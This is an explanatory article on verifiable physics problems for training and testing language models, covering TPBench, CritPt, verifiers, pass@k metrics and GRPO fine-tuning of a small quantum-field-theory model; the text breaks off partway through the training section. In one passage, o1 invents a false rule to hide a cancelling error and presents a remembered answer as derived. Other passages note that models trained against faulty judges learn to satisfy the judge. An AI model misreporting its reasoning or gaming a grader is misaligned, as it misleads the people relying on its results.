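# Verifiable problems as training and tests for language-model reasoning in theoretical physics

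## What makes a physics problem verifiable, and why models learn from such problems

Theoretical physicists work out what mathematical models of nature imply, for instance how a particle scatters or how the early universe expanded. Since 2024, large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become able to do more and more of the calculations this requires. Researchers rely heavily on verifiable problems to train and test these language models. A problem is verifiable if a person or a program can check its final answer, against a known result or by a computation, without judging the whole argument behind it.

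Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, give an undergraduate example. A photon of energy E hits an electron at rest and flies off at an angle θ. What is its angular frequency ω afterwards? Conservation of energy and momentum gives

ω = 1 / [ħ/E + (ħ/mc²)(1 − cos θ)],

where m is the electron's mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Anyone who puts numbers into this formula gets a number out. If the photon starts with 511 keV, which is the electron's rest energy, and scatters through 90 degrees, it loses half its energy and ω comes to about 3.9 × 10²⁰ radians per second. A short program can tell whether a solver got that right.

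The photon question is closed-ended, meant to have one definite answer, but much of physics research is open-ended. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, describes how Robert Laughlin set out in 1983 to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which the sideways conductance of a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field settles at certain fractions of a natural unit. No computer could do a direct calculation for so many interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed a wavefunction with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour. The guess earned him a Nobel Prize. No answer key could have contained it, because choosing the approximation was the research.

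Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TheoPhysEval* that a physicist has a concrete answer to verify only after building a theory, finding a question worth asking about it and turning that question into a calculation.

### Verifiers and reference solutions

The verifier, or grader, is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer is correct. It usually compares the answer with a reference solution from the problem's makers. For the photon question, Chung and colleagues ask for the answer as a short Python function. Their program runs that function and the reference function on the same inputs and compares the outputs, so a formula that looks different from the reference but always gives the same values still passes.

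The method works less well when the answer is more complicated. A curved spacetime, for example, has infinitely many correct descriptions, one for each choice of coordinates, and no simple program recognises them all. One alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that checks whether the answer matches the reference solution. Chandra and colleagues decided against one because it would introduce its own errors, and rewrote their questions instead. One physicist had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles with little mass, turn into photons inside a material. The team added values for the axion's mass and speed and for the properties of the material, so that the answer was a pair of numbers instead of a formula.

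A test also stops measuring reasoning if the model has already seen the answers. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, is hard to avoid because models learn from most of the public internet. Kagan-Kans (2026) therefore concludes, in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, that a fair test needs problems that have never appeared online. Changing the parameters of a published calculation can produce such a problem, if nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

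Many newer tests evaluate agents rather than models alone. An agent is a language model with tools such as code execution and web search. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness, so the same model can score differently in a different harness.

### What a clear measure of success makes possible

The measure can serve as a reward in training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the older method, trains a model to imitate given solutions token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For each question, the model writes several solutions, and the verifier scores each of them 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make solutions like those scored 1 more likely and solutions like those scored 0 less likely.

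RLVR takes advantage of tasks that are easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku may take an hour to fill in but only a few seconds to check. He and colleagues had a language model write 418 kinds of puzzle in code, each with its own verifier. In one, the solver must find the route across a grid of digits with the smallest sum, moving only right or down, and a few lines of code compute that minimum. They then trained a small 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 such puzzles. Its score on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 9.8% to 14.0%, although the training included no dedicated mathematics data. In a separate comparison on general reasoning tasks, training with verifiers written in code improved the starting model's score by 14% in relative terms, compared with 4% for training on model-generated answers with neither code nor a verifier. The results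 suggest that skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to others, though a small model working on puzzles is very different from a frontier model working on physics.

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) generalizes this into a rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. According to Wei, a task is good for training when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result correlates closely with the solution's quality. Ideally the check also ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. When they hold, a model can go through many training steps, each with a strong signal. The photon question meets all of these conditions except the ranking.

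Wei's evidence for the "law" is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. Wei also observes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. This weakens the inference, because the record then contains few hard-to-check tasks that could test the law.

A verifier is also useful after training, because a system can produce many attempts and keep the best. Google's AlphaEvolve does this for problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. It proposes arrangements, and a program scores them. Physics calculations are harder to check because a researcher who needs the answer has no reference solution to compare with. The check has to come from the problem itself or from the individual steps of the derivation. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) compares methods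 for choosing among attempts at the TPBench problems. One of these methods uses a verifier that draws on SymPy, a Python library for computer algebra.

Finally, a clear measure allows researchers to compare one model with the next. Language models give different answers on different tries, so a score has to state how it treats repeated attempts. mean@k is the average share of k independent attempts that are correct. pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The two can differ a great deal. Take a test of 100 problems with four attempts at each, and two imaginary models:

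| Model | mean@4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 50 problems, never the other 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every problem half the time | 50% | about 94% |

The erratic model misses a problem only when all four attempts fail, which happens with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. It therefore solves 15/16 of the problems at least once.

Real models fall in between. Chung and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, five attempts at each of their eight easiest problems. It was right in 45% of attempts and solved seven of the eight problems at least once. For someone who asks a model a question once and can't check the answer, mean@k is the more relevant measure. The pass@k score is the highest a system could reach with k attempts and a perfect verifier to pick out a correct answer.

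### Physics beside mathematics and code

Programmers check code by running it against test cases, but mathematicians can go further and check an entire argument in a proof-checking language such as Lean. An author writes every definition, assumption and step as code, and Lean's core program accepts the proof only if the conclusion follows. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives a very small example from physics. It defines a particle as an object with a velocity and a positive mass, defines the particle's kinetic energy as ½mv², and proves in Lean that this energy is never negative.

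Lean has then established a fact about the particle they defined. Krippendorf and colleagues leave it to scientific judgment and, where relevant, experiment to determine whether the definition expresses the intended physics and whether it suits the system under study. For example, it would not suit an electron near the speed of light, whose kinetic energy is not ½mv².

A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one can be hard to spot. *AxQM* (2026), a set of Lean problems in quantum mechanics, lists errors from earlier collections of similar problems. One error concerns a claim that a quantity f(m) shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, which requires a single constant K with f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. The Lean version let K vary with m, so any quantity satisfied it, because K could be set to m times f(m). Lean correctly accepts a proof of this version, but the proof does not establish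 the intended claim.

Mathematicians face the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. As a reason to want such code, it notes that three of the papers, all released without it, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

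Physics adds difficulties that a better proof checker would not remove. Some are only matters of convention. For example, a solver who reports a photon's ordinary frequency instead of its angular frequency is off by a factor of 2π even though the physics is right. Approximation is a more serious difficulty. Most calculations in particle physics use perturbation theory, which writes the answer as a series in powers of a small number, the strength of the interaction. Chung and colleagues note that such a series often converges only when that number is zero. Physicists stop after a few terms and take the size of the next term as a rough estimate of the error, usually with no exact result to compare with. They also know that some real effects contribute exactly zero to every term.

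In a bolder example from Sous, Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher studied phase transitions by solving the problem in 4 − ε dimensions, as an expansion around four that treats ε as small. They then set ε = 1 to return to three dimensions, even though 1 is not small. A proof checker could confirm every coefficient of the expansion without showing that the result at ε = 1 describes a real magnet. To judge that, physicists check whether the result fits theories they already trust and, in the end, whether it agrees with experiment.

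Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, use this difference to explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics. Mathematics and code often come with "cheap, mechanical and binary verification", which lets a model learn by trial and error. Problems in theoretical physics are stated less formally, breakthroughs require new ways of understanding nature, and the validity of a result may depend on physical plausibility, established theory and experiment. Results up to October 2026 are consistent with this explanation. Chandra and colleagues list important open problems in mathematics that AI agents had solved by then, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but report no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics.

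Liu and colleagues call this "one plausible reason", and they are right to be cautious, because their paper also gives another. Quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, has far fewer verifiable training problems than mathematics and code, and its literature is technical and scattered. A shortage of problems is easier to fix than a difference in kind between the subjects. The strongest models in the study also correctly answered more than 95% of its 75 field-theory questions, all of which have closed-form answers. The argument therefore seems to explain slow progress in discovery better than it explains any weakness in calculation.

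### Rewards where no exact check exists

The main objection to this argument is that training may not need an exact check. An LLM judge can instead score an essay, a research plan or a derivation against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the simplest case of this method, in which the only criterion, with weight one, is that the answer matches the known answer. On this view, training could extend beyond exactly checkable problems to the open-ended parts of physics.

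Some of the evidence supports the objection. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining exact rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a final-answer check would miss. This matters in physics because agreement with a number does not by itself make an analytical argument valid, as *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built on recent research papers, points out.

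Models can be trained with rubrics when there is no exact check, but the reward is then only as good as the judge, and a model trained against a faulty judge learns to write whatever the judge accepts. In early 2025 Chung and colleagues had GPT-4o grade whole solutions from A to D, giving it the expert's solution for reference. About one in five of the solutions that received an A had failed the automatic check of the final answer. Judges have improved since then, and a stronger model would presumably do better on the same task. It is less clear that a better judge would help with a problem like Laughlin's. A rubric written in 1983 might have required the right symmetry and the right limiting behaviour. Laughlin's wavefunction would have met both criteria, but so might others that describe no real material, and telling them apart would have taken numerical work or an experiment.

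## TPBench and CritPt: turning physics research problems into gradable questions

Many steps in an original physics paper have a definite answer, even when nobody could have written an answer key for the main result, as with Laughlin's wavefunction. Two benchmarks from 2025 test language models on such steps. TPBench, which Chung and colleagues released in February, has 57 problems, mostly in cosmology and high-energy theory. CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test, pronounced "critical point") followed in September with 71 longer problems from across physics.

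### From a derivation to a Python function

TPBench has five difficulty levels. Problems at levels 1 to 4 range from easy undergraduate to hard graduate work and could appear in a homework set or an exam. Level 5 problems could be nontrivial steps in a published paper, though never a whole paper, and a good graduate student could solve most of them. Chung and colleagues wrote almost half of the problems specifically for the benchmark, including most of those at levels 3 to 5. The others draw on the team's course material and, in a few cases, on very recent papers. The team published ten problems with solutions and kept the rest private.

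One of the public level 5 problems comes from cosmology. Galaxies form inside halos, dense clumps of dark matter that show roughly where matter is. Let δ be the excess of matter at some place, so that δ = 0.1 means 10% more than average. In a simple model, the density of halos is proportional to 1 + bδ, where the number b, called the bias, measures how strongly halos follow matter. If δ is negative enough, 1 + bδ drops below zero, which is impossible for a density, so a simulation sets negative values to zero. The task is to find the actual bias of the simulated halos, given that δ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

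Deriving the answer takes four steps. In them, t = 1/(|b|σ), φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x.

1. The quantity 1 + bδ is positive with probability Φ(t).
2. After the cut, its average is Φ(t) + |b|σφ(t). This is slightly more than 1, because the cut removes only negative values.
3. Its covariance with δ is bσ²Φ(t), because the halo density responds to δ only where the cut does not apply.
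4. The bias is the covariance divided by σ² and by the average: bΦ(t) / [Φ(t) + |b|σφ(t)].

As with the photon question, TPBench asks for the answer as a Python function. Here it could be:

```python
from math import erf, exp, pi, sqrt

def halo_bias(b, sigma):
    t = 1 / (abs(b) * sigma)
    Phi = (1 + erf(t / sqrt(2))) / 2
    phi = exp(-t**2 / 2) / sqrt(2 * pi)
    return b * Phi / (Phi + abs(b) * sigma * phi)
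```

The grading program compares this function's outputs with those of the reference function, with a small tolerance for rounding. Much depends on which inputs it uses. Suppose one solver forgets the cut and simply returns b, and another writes b where the formula needs |b|:

| Input | Correct function | Returns b | Uses b for \|b\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
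| b = 1, σ = 1 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| b = −1, σ = 1 | −0.777 | −1.000 | 1.904 |

When σ is small, the cut almost never applies, so both wrong answers pass, but both fail on the third input. Chung and colleagues therefore chose test inputs from different ranges, including negative and complex numbers where these make sense. Code that crashes or runs for more than 30 seconds counts as wrong.

### What the format excludes

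The final answer to a TPBench problem must be an algebraic expression. The solution may use tensors, derivatives, integrals and curved spaces, but the answer can't contain them because each allows too many equivalent forms. For example, physicists derive a field's equations of motion from a quantity called the action. Two formulas for the action describe the same physics if they differ only by a term that integrates to zero over all of space, but a program that compares their values at a few points would mark one of them wrong. Chung and colleagues have set aside some such problems until someone writes a better verifier.

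This is a significant limitation in a test of theoretical physics, where the result of a calculation is often an equation rather than a number. The format also leaves out establishing why a question matters, which Chung and colleagues consider one of the most important steps in research.

A check of the final answer can also pass a bad solution, such as one with two mistakes that cancel. In one particle-physics problem, OpenAI's o1 wrote a product containing (1 + γ₅)(1 − γ₅), which is zero because the square of the matrix γ₅ is one. The model then made up a rule that the two factors must stay apart so that the result does not vanish, and gave the correct answer, which it had apparently guessed or remembered.

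Grading whole solutions from A to D, as GPT-4o did for the team, can catch such cases. More than nine in ten of the solutions graded C or D also failed the automatic check. The two methods disagreed about good work, especially on the hardest problems. At level 5, o3-mini received an A for 36 of its 55 attempts, but the automatic check accepted only about eight. GPT-4o often could not tell whether two complicated expressions were equal. A comparison with human grading showed that its grades were reasonably reliable at levels 1 and 2 but unreliable at levels 4 and 5. Chung and colleagues therefore based their main results on the automatic check, even though they consider grading whole solutions better in principle.

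### Scores by level

The table gives the average share of correct attempts. The first four rows are from February 2025, with five attempts per problem. The last row is from *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (June 2025), which used 50 attempts and gives no figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro below level 4.

| Model | Level 1 (8 problems) | Level 2 (13) | Level 3 (11) | Level 4 (14) | Level 5 (11) |
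|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 86% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 98% | 76% | 49% | 7% |
| o1 | 85% | 97% | 76% | 34% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | – | 63% | 29% |

The best score at level 4 rose from 9% to 57% in the eight months between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025. Chung and colleagues suggest that o1 and o3-mini scored differently at level 5 because o1 may have had broader knowledge of the literature, but the gap is about two attempts out of 55 and may be due to chance.

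The June 2025 figures seem to be the newest published scores by level. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the table shows how older models performed.

The errors behind these scores were often simple. Models dropped minus signs and factors of i, or stopped an expansion too early. In one case, o1 and o3-mini had to find the leading real term of an expression for small k. The k² terms cancel, so the answer is proportional to k⁴, but both models usually assumed it was proportional to k². When prompted to write code for SymPy, a Python algebra library, they could produce code that gave the right answer.

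When a calculation became long, models tended to reproduce published results. One problem required calculating a correction to a particle's magnetic moment for an interaction with an extra factor of 1/√2. The model gave a known result instead and missed the factor. Small changes like this are an easy way to check whether a model calculated its answer or reproduced it from memory.

### Choosing among fifty attempts

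Since SymPy could do the algebra that models got wrong, Chung and colleagues told models to check each step with it while solving a problem. This fixed a few mistakes on easy problems, but more often it disrupted the reasoning and made the result worse.

The June 2025 follow-up, by much the same team, applied SymPy after the model had finished. For each problem at levels 3 to 5, the team collected 50 solutions from one model and compared several ways of choosing among them. The team used the reference solution only to grade the final choice.

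The simplest method is a majority vote. A program runs the 50 functions on the same inputs and picks the answer that occurs most often. This works when a model is right more often than it makes any one mistake, so it fails when the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

The second method uses the model to check its own solutions. The team kept one solution for each distinct answer, asked the model ten times whether each one was correct, and selected the solution with the most yes votes.

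The third method lets this judge run code. An agent splits each solution into steps, about eight on average, and writes a SymPy script to recompute a step where it can (83% of the time). It then accepts or rejects the whole solution. The method repeats this check ten times and keeps the solutions with the highest acceptance rates. If more than one remains, the model compares them in pairs. On the halo problem, this procedure found a solution in which one of the averages over the cut-off bell curve was wrong by a factor of σ.

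For comparison, the team also tried having the model rethink a single solution over several rounds. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

| Method | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (average) | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Four extra rounds of rethinking | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Model judges its own solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Check with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
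| Perfect choice (pass@50) | 85.7% | 63.6% |

At level 5 the SymPy check nearly doubled the score of a single attempt, but the level has only 11 problems. The check solved six of them (54.5%), compared with four for the majority vote and seven for a perfect choice. At level 4 it solved one problem fewer than the majority vote. Results with other models give the method some support. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved eight of the 14 level 4 problems, compared with five for the majority vote and an average of 13.1% for single attempts. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it solved one more problem than the majority vote at level 5 and the same number at level 4.

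Self-judging did surprisingly badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 52.5% on single attempts at level 3 but only 18.2% when it chose among its own answers. This may be partly because the method keeps one copy of each distinct answer, so a correct answer that 30 attempts agree on counts for no more than a mistake that occurred once. A weak judge can't make up for that lost information. The SymPy method discards the same information but has a much better judge.

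That judge is also imperfect. SymPy handles ordinary algebra, derivatives and integrals well, but it handles approximations and limits only partly and cannot do general tensor calculations or the path integrals of quantum field theory. The agent sometimes rejected a correct solution because it contained a step that SymPy could not check. In 31% of problems the method fell back on comparing solutions in pairs, where the model did little better than chance. The gains were also levelling off at around 50 attempts with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model for which the team varied the number of attempts.

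Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% with either the SymPy check or the majority vote on 20 hard problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The team suggests that step-by-step algebra checks matter more in theoretical physics because its calculations are more complicated. That is plausible, but the samples are too small to settle it.

### CritPt: questions that search and guessing cannot answer

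The 71 challenges in CritPt are meant to resemble small research projects, the kind of warm-up exercise a supervisor might give a new graduate student. More than 50 physicists, from senior PhD students to professors, wrote them from their own research (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*). The most common fields are condensed matter physics, with 25 challenges, and quantum information, with 17, and nearly half of the challenges belong to more than one field. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. A draft usually went through at least three rounds of revision, and researchers from neighbouring fields then reviewed it.

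Every challenge has one definite answer, so the challenges are closed-ended in the sense that matters for research. Zhu and colleagues call the questions open-ended, as does the research group Epoch AI in its summary of the benchmark, meaning that a solver has to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list.

CritPt's challenges were designed so that nobody could look up the answers. Some change the conditions of a published result. Others apply a known method to a system where its use is not obvious, or ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out. The knowledge needed to solve them is public, but the team released the solution to only one challenge, as an example. The other 70 form the test. Giving GPT-5 web search in addition to a tool for running code raised its score only from 10.6% to 12.6%. The small gain is consistent with the answers not being online, but it could also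 mean that GPT-5 searches badly.

Even a secret answer can be easy to guess, because results in physics are often simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, and very different materials can share the same topological number. A model could give the right value without analysing the system. CritPt therefore asks for quantities that depend on the system's details, usually long decimals, large integers or complicated formulas. Where yes-or-no questions were unavoidable, it groups several together and requires every answer to be right. Random guessing on five such questions would succeed once in 32 tries on average.

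### A worked challenge

The published example concerns errors in a quantum computer. A simple code stores two logical qubits, the units of quantum information, in four physical ones. It can detect some errors but can't correct them, so the user discards any run in which it detects one. After each two-qubit gate, an error occurs with probability p and takes one of 15 equally likely forms. The task is to find the fidelity, which measures how close the final state is to the intended one and equals 1 for a perfect match.

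The challenge comes with three smaller questions, called checkpoints. In the simplest, two gates each prepare a separate pair of qubits. Three of the 15 error forms leave a pair's state unchanged, so each pair's state remains correct with probability 1 − 12p/15. The fidelity of the whole state is therefore (1 − 12p/15)².

The next checkpoint asks for the fidelity after the user has discarded the runs with detected errors. The 12 harmful forms fall into three kinds of damage, each with probability 4p/15. The code misses the damage only if both pairs suffer the same kind, which happens with probability 3 × (4p/15)² = 16p²/75. The share of runs that the user keeps is 1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75, so the fidelity is

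1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75).

If gates fail 1% of the time, detection cuts the final error from about 1.6% to about 0.002%.

The full challenge uses a different circuit with five two-qubit gates and an extra qubit that helps to detect errors. Each gate can work or fail in one of 15 ways, which gives 16⁵, or just over a million, combinations. The expert who wrote the problem says a solver needs to write code to count them. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two polynomials of degree five, with coefficients such as 262144/253125, so a model is very unlikely to guess it.

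### The grader and the checkpoints

CritPt separates solving a problem from formatting the answer, which keeps the code format from interfering with the physics reasoning. The model first writes its solution freely. It then receives a second prompt with instructions to copy the final answer into a code template without further reasoning.

A grading script written for the problem then checks the answer without an LLM judge. It compares numbers within a tolerance the expert set and uses SymPy to test whether formulas are equal. For answers too complicated for SymPy, it runs a Python function on test inputs, as TPBench does. An answer with several parts counts as correct only if every part is correct.

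The 190 checkpoints, two to four per challenge, show where a model fails. In the quantum example, GPT-5 without tools solved the first two checkpoints in all five attempts and the final one in none. With code execution, it solved the full challenge in four of five attempts. Apparently, it could do the physics without tools but needed code for the count over a million cases.

Zhu and colleagues ran the checkpoints in two ways. The model either carried its own earlier answers forward, right or wrong, or received the expert's answer before moving on. Across the whole test, GPT-5 without tools solved 15.3% of checkpoints when it used its own answers and 20.0% when it received the expert's, compared with 5.7% of full challenges. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps therefore explain only part of its failures.

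Zhu and colleagues also counted how many challenges each model solved in at least four of five attempts. Every model scored zero on this measure except GPT-5, which scored 10.0% with code and web search, against an average accuracy of 12.6%. They read the results as a sharp drop for all models and a sign of unreliable reasoning. GPT-5's drop seems milder, because the seven of 70 challenges it solved consistently account for at least 28 of its roughly 44 correct attempts. It failed on most challenges but was usually right on those it could solve.

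### Published scores and an early dispute

At launch, GPT-5 had the best result without tools, 5.7%, and no other model scored more than 2%. Later scores come from the *CritPt Benchmark*, a public leaderboard maintained by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. It covers the 70 private challenges, and models run without an agent harness. The Decoder reported that in late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 9.1%, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 4.9%. According to Sous, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 32% by September 2026, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the latest leaderboard with 35.7%.

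In the expert audit *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) disputes these later scores and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the 54 challenges that remained after expert review, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

A later revision, CritPt v2, also has 70 problems. When it came out, each of seven frontier models solved the same 30 problems in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 out of the set it uses to rank models, because they no longer separate the best models from one another. Each of the seven must have scored at least 43% on the full revised test, more than any model has scored on the original. Some of that difference may come from corrections to the problems, and some may arise because v2 lets models run code. Code execution alone nearly doubled GPT-5's score on the original challenges in 2025, so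 scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

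## Training a small model on quantum field theory problems

TPBench and CritPt measure what models can already do. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of problems to train a model. They compared reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions from stronger models. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek-7B), is open and, at 7 billion parameters, small enough for a university group to train. Four of the six researchers had also worked on TPBench.

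Quantum field theory describes particles as ripples in fields that fill all of space. Physicists use it to calculate, for example, how likely two particles are to scatter off each other.

Few published problems in this field have answers that a program can check, so the team had AI models write more than 2,500 new ones for training.

### Five kinds of checkable task

The team began with problems that end in a number, but these left out much of what theorists do. They settled on five kinds of task:

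| Task | What the model returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | A number or numerical function | The finite constant in an integral |
| Hidden coefficient | The constants in a formula that the solver must derive | The number C in F = C·v |
| Ratio or comparison | A ratio, or a yes or no | The relative sign of two scattering amplitudes |
| Classification | A label from a fixed list | "Bosonic" or "fermionic" |
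| Consistency check | True or false | Whether an energy operator is Hermitian, as it must be to give real energies |

Hidden coefficients are by far the most common, with 54 of the 80 problems in one of the validation sets. A published example concerns a field Φ that has a constant value, v/√2, in its lowest-energy state. Disturbances around that value come in two kinds, h and π, so that

Φ = (v + h + iπ)/√2.

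The π ripples have no mass. A constant F measures how strongly a conserved current J, similar to an electric current, can create them. The task is to find C, given that F = C·v.

The current is J = i[(∂Φ†)Φ − Φ†(∂Φ)], where ∂ stands for a rate of change in space or time and † for the complex conjugate. A solver needs only the terms that contain a single h or π. The first product then becomes v(∂h − i∂π)/2 and the second v(∂h + i∂π)/2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves −iv∂π, and multiplying by i gives J = v∂π. The current therefore creates π ripples with strength F = v, and C = 1.

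A model could easily have guessed that answer, and it can guess a true-or-false answer correctly half the time. CritPt is designed to avoid such questions. In training, a lucky guess can earn the same reward as a correct derivation.

### From 4,602 drafts to 2,829 problems

The team wrote a list of 115 topics at four levels, from advanced undergraduate to postgraduate. For each problem, they gave Google's Gemini a topic and a target difficulty (Easy, Medium or Hard), and it produced a question, a worked solution, a reference Python function and inputs for testing it. The prompt also included short summaries of earlier problems on the same topic to keep Gemini from repeating them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the Easy and Medium problems, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Hard ones.

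Frontier models then rated the drafts on points such as whether the question was unambiguous and the solution complete. A draft was kept only if every rating was "Excellent". Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the Easy and Medium drafts in one round, while the Hard drafts went through three rounds, two with GPT-5 and one with Gemini 3 Pro.

Finally, GPT-5 tried to solve each remaining problem. The team kept an Easy or Medium problem if GPT-5's single attempt matched Gemini's answer, and a Hard problem if at least one of three attempts matched it.

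| Problems left | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,452 | 1,650 | 1,500 |
| After the quality ratings | 1,350 | 1,441 | 908 |
| After GPT-5's check | 1,106 | 1,092 | 631 |

The check relies on the assumption that two models rarely make the same mistake. This is reasonable for slips in algebra but less safe for misconceptions that both models could have learned from the same textbooks. The check also discards valid problems that GPT-5 could not solve. The team accepted this loss because a 7-billion-parameter model could not have solved those problems either.

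The team set aside 80 problems at each difficulty for validation and used the remaining 2,589 for training. To test whether any gains carried over to human-written problems, they also adapted 480 exercises from textbooks, exercise books and MIT courses on quantum field theory, and 333 from teaching material in physics papers, many of them on other subjects such as general relativity. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote these to fit the format. For instance, an exercise to show that certain infinities cancel became a request for the coefficients of the infinite terms.

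Writing and rating cost about 25 cents per problem, and GPT-5's attempts cost about $1,000 in total. The whole collection, including the adapted exercises, cost about $2,500. By comparison, each of CritPt's 71 challenges took more than 40 hours of expert work.

Grading works as in TPBench, with a tolerance of one in a million and a ten-second time limit for the code. The reference code or the grading program failed only 91 times in 140,058 graded attempts.

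### How GRPO turns grades into training

Woodward and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well the first will do on each question, and rewards attempts that score higher than predicted. GRPO does not need the second model. The first model attempts each question many times, and GRPO uses the average score of those attempts in place of the prediction.

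Suppose the model makes K attempts, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The group-relative advantage of that attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ),

where r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If M attempts are correct, then r̄ = M/K and s = √[(M/K)(1 − M/K)].

The team used 32 attempts. If 8 of them are correct, the average score is 8/32 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The 32 advantages add up to zero.

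The training step then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, with a cap on how far a single update can go. For the model's own correct solutions, this works much like SFT. But GRPO also lowers the probability of the wrong ones, and its weights depend on how the rest of the group did:

| Correct attempts out of 32 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Sum over correct attempts |
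|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 | 5.6 |
| 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 13.9 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 16.0 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the model's attempts at a question all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It learns most when about half of its attempts are correct.

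Very hard problems therefore provide little signal. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the example of p = 0.1 and 16 attempts, where nearly one group in five contains no correct answer. On the Hard problems, DeepSeek-7B started with a success rate of 0.3%. With 32 attempts per problem, (1 − 0.003)³² ≈ 0.91, so at least nine groups in ten would have provided no signal. The true share would be higher because problems vary in difficulty, and those harder than average add more groups with no correct answer than the easier ones remove.

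*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared versions of a model from different points in training and found that the model performed worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt (a correlation of −0.86).

The table also shows a problem with rare successes. When only one of 32 attempts is correct, it gets more than three times the weight of each correct attempt in a group where eight are correct. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) criticises the algorithm for such disproportionate weights. If the one success was a lucky guess at a sign or a label, it still gets the full +5.57.

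One remedy is to make hard problems temporarily easier. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gave models the start of a correct solution, adjusted its length so that about half of the attempts succeeded, and withdrew the help before the end of training. With the same compute as plain GRPO, this more than doubled the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems. Woodward and colleagues used a simpler method and trained on easier problems.

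### Gains from easy problems

The RLVR run used only the 1,026 Easy training problems. At each step, the model attempted four problems 32 times each. The team kept the version from step 2,200, after about 280,000 attempts. The run took 640 GPU-hours, or almost a week on four Nvidia H200 chips.

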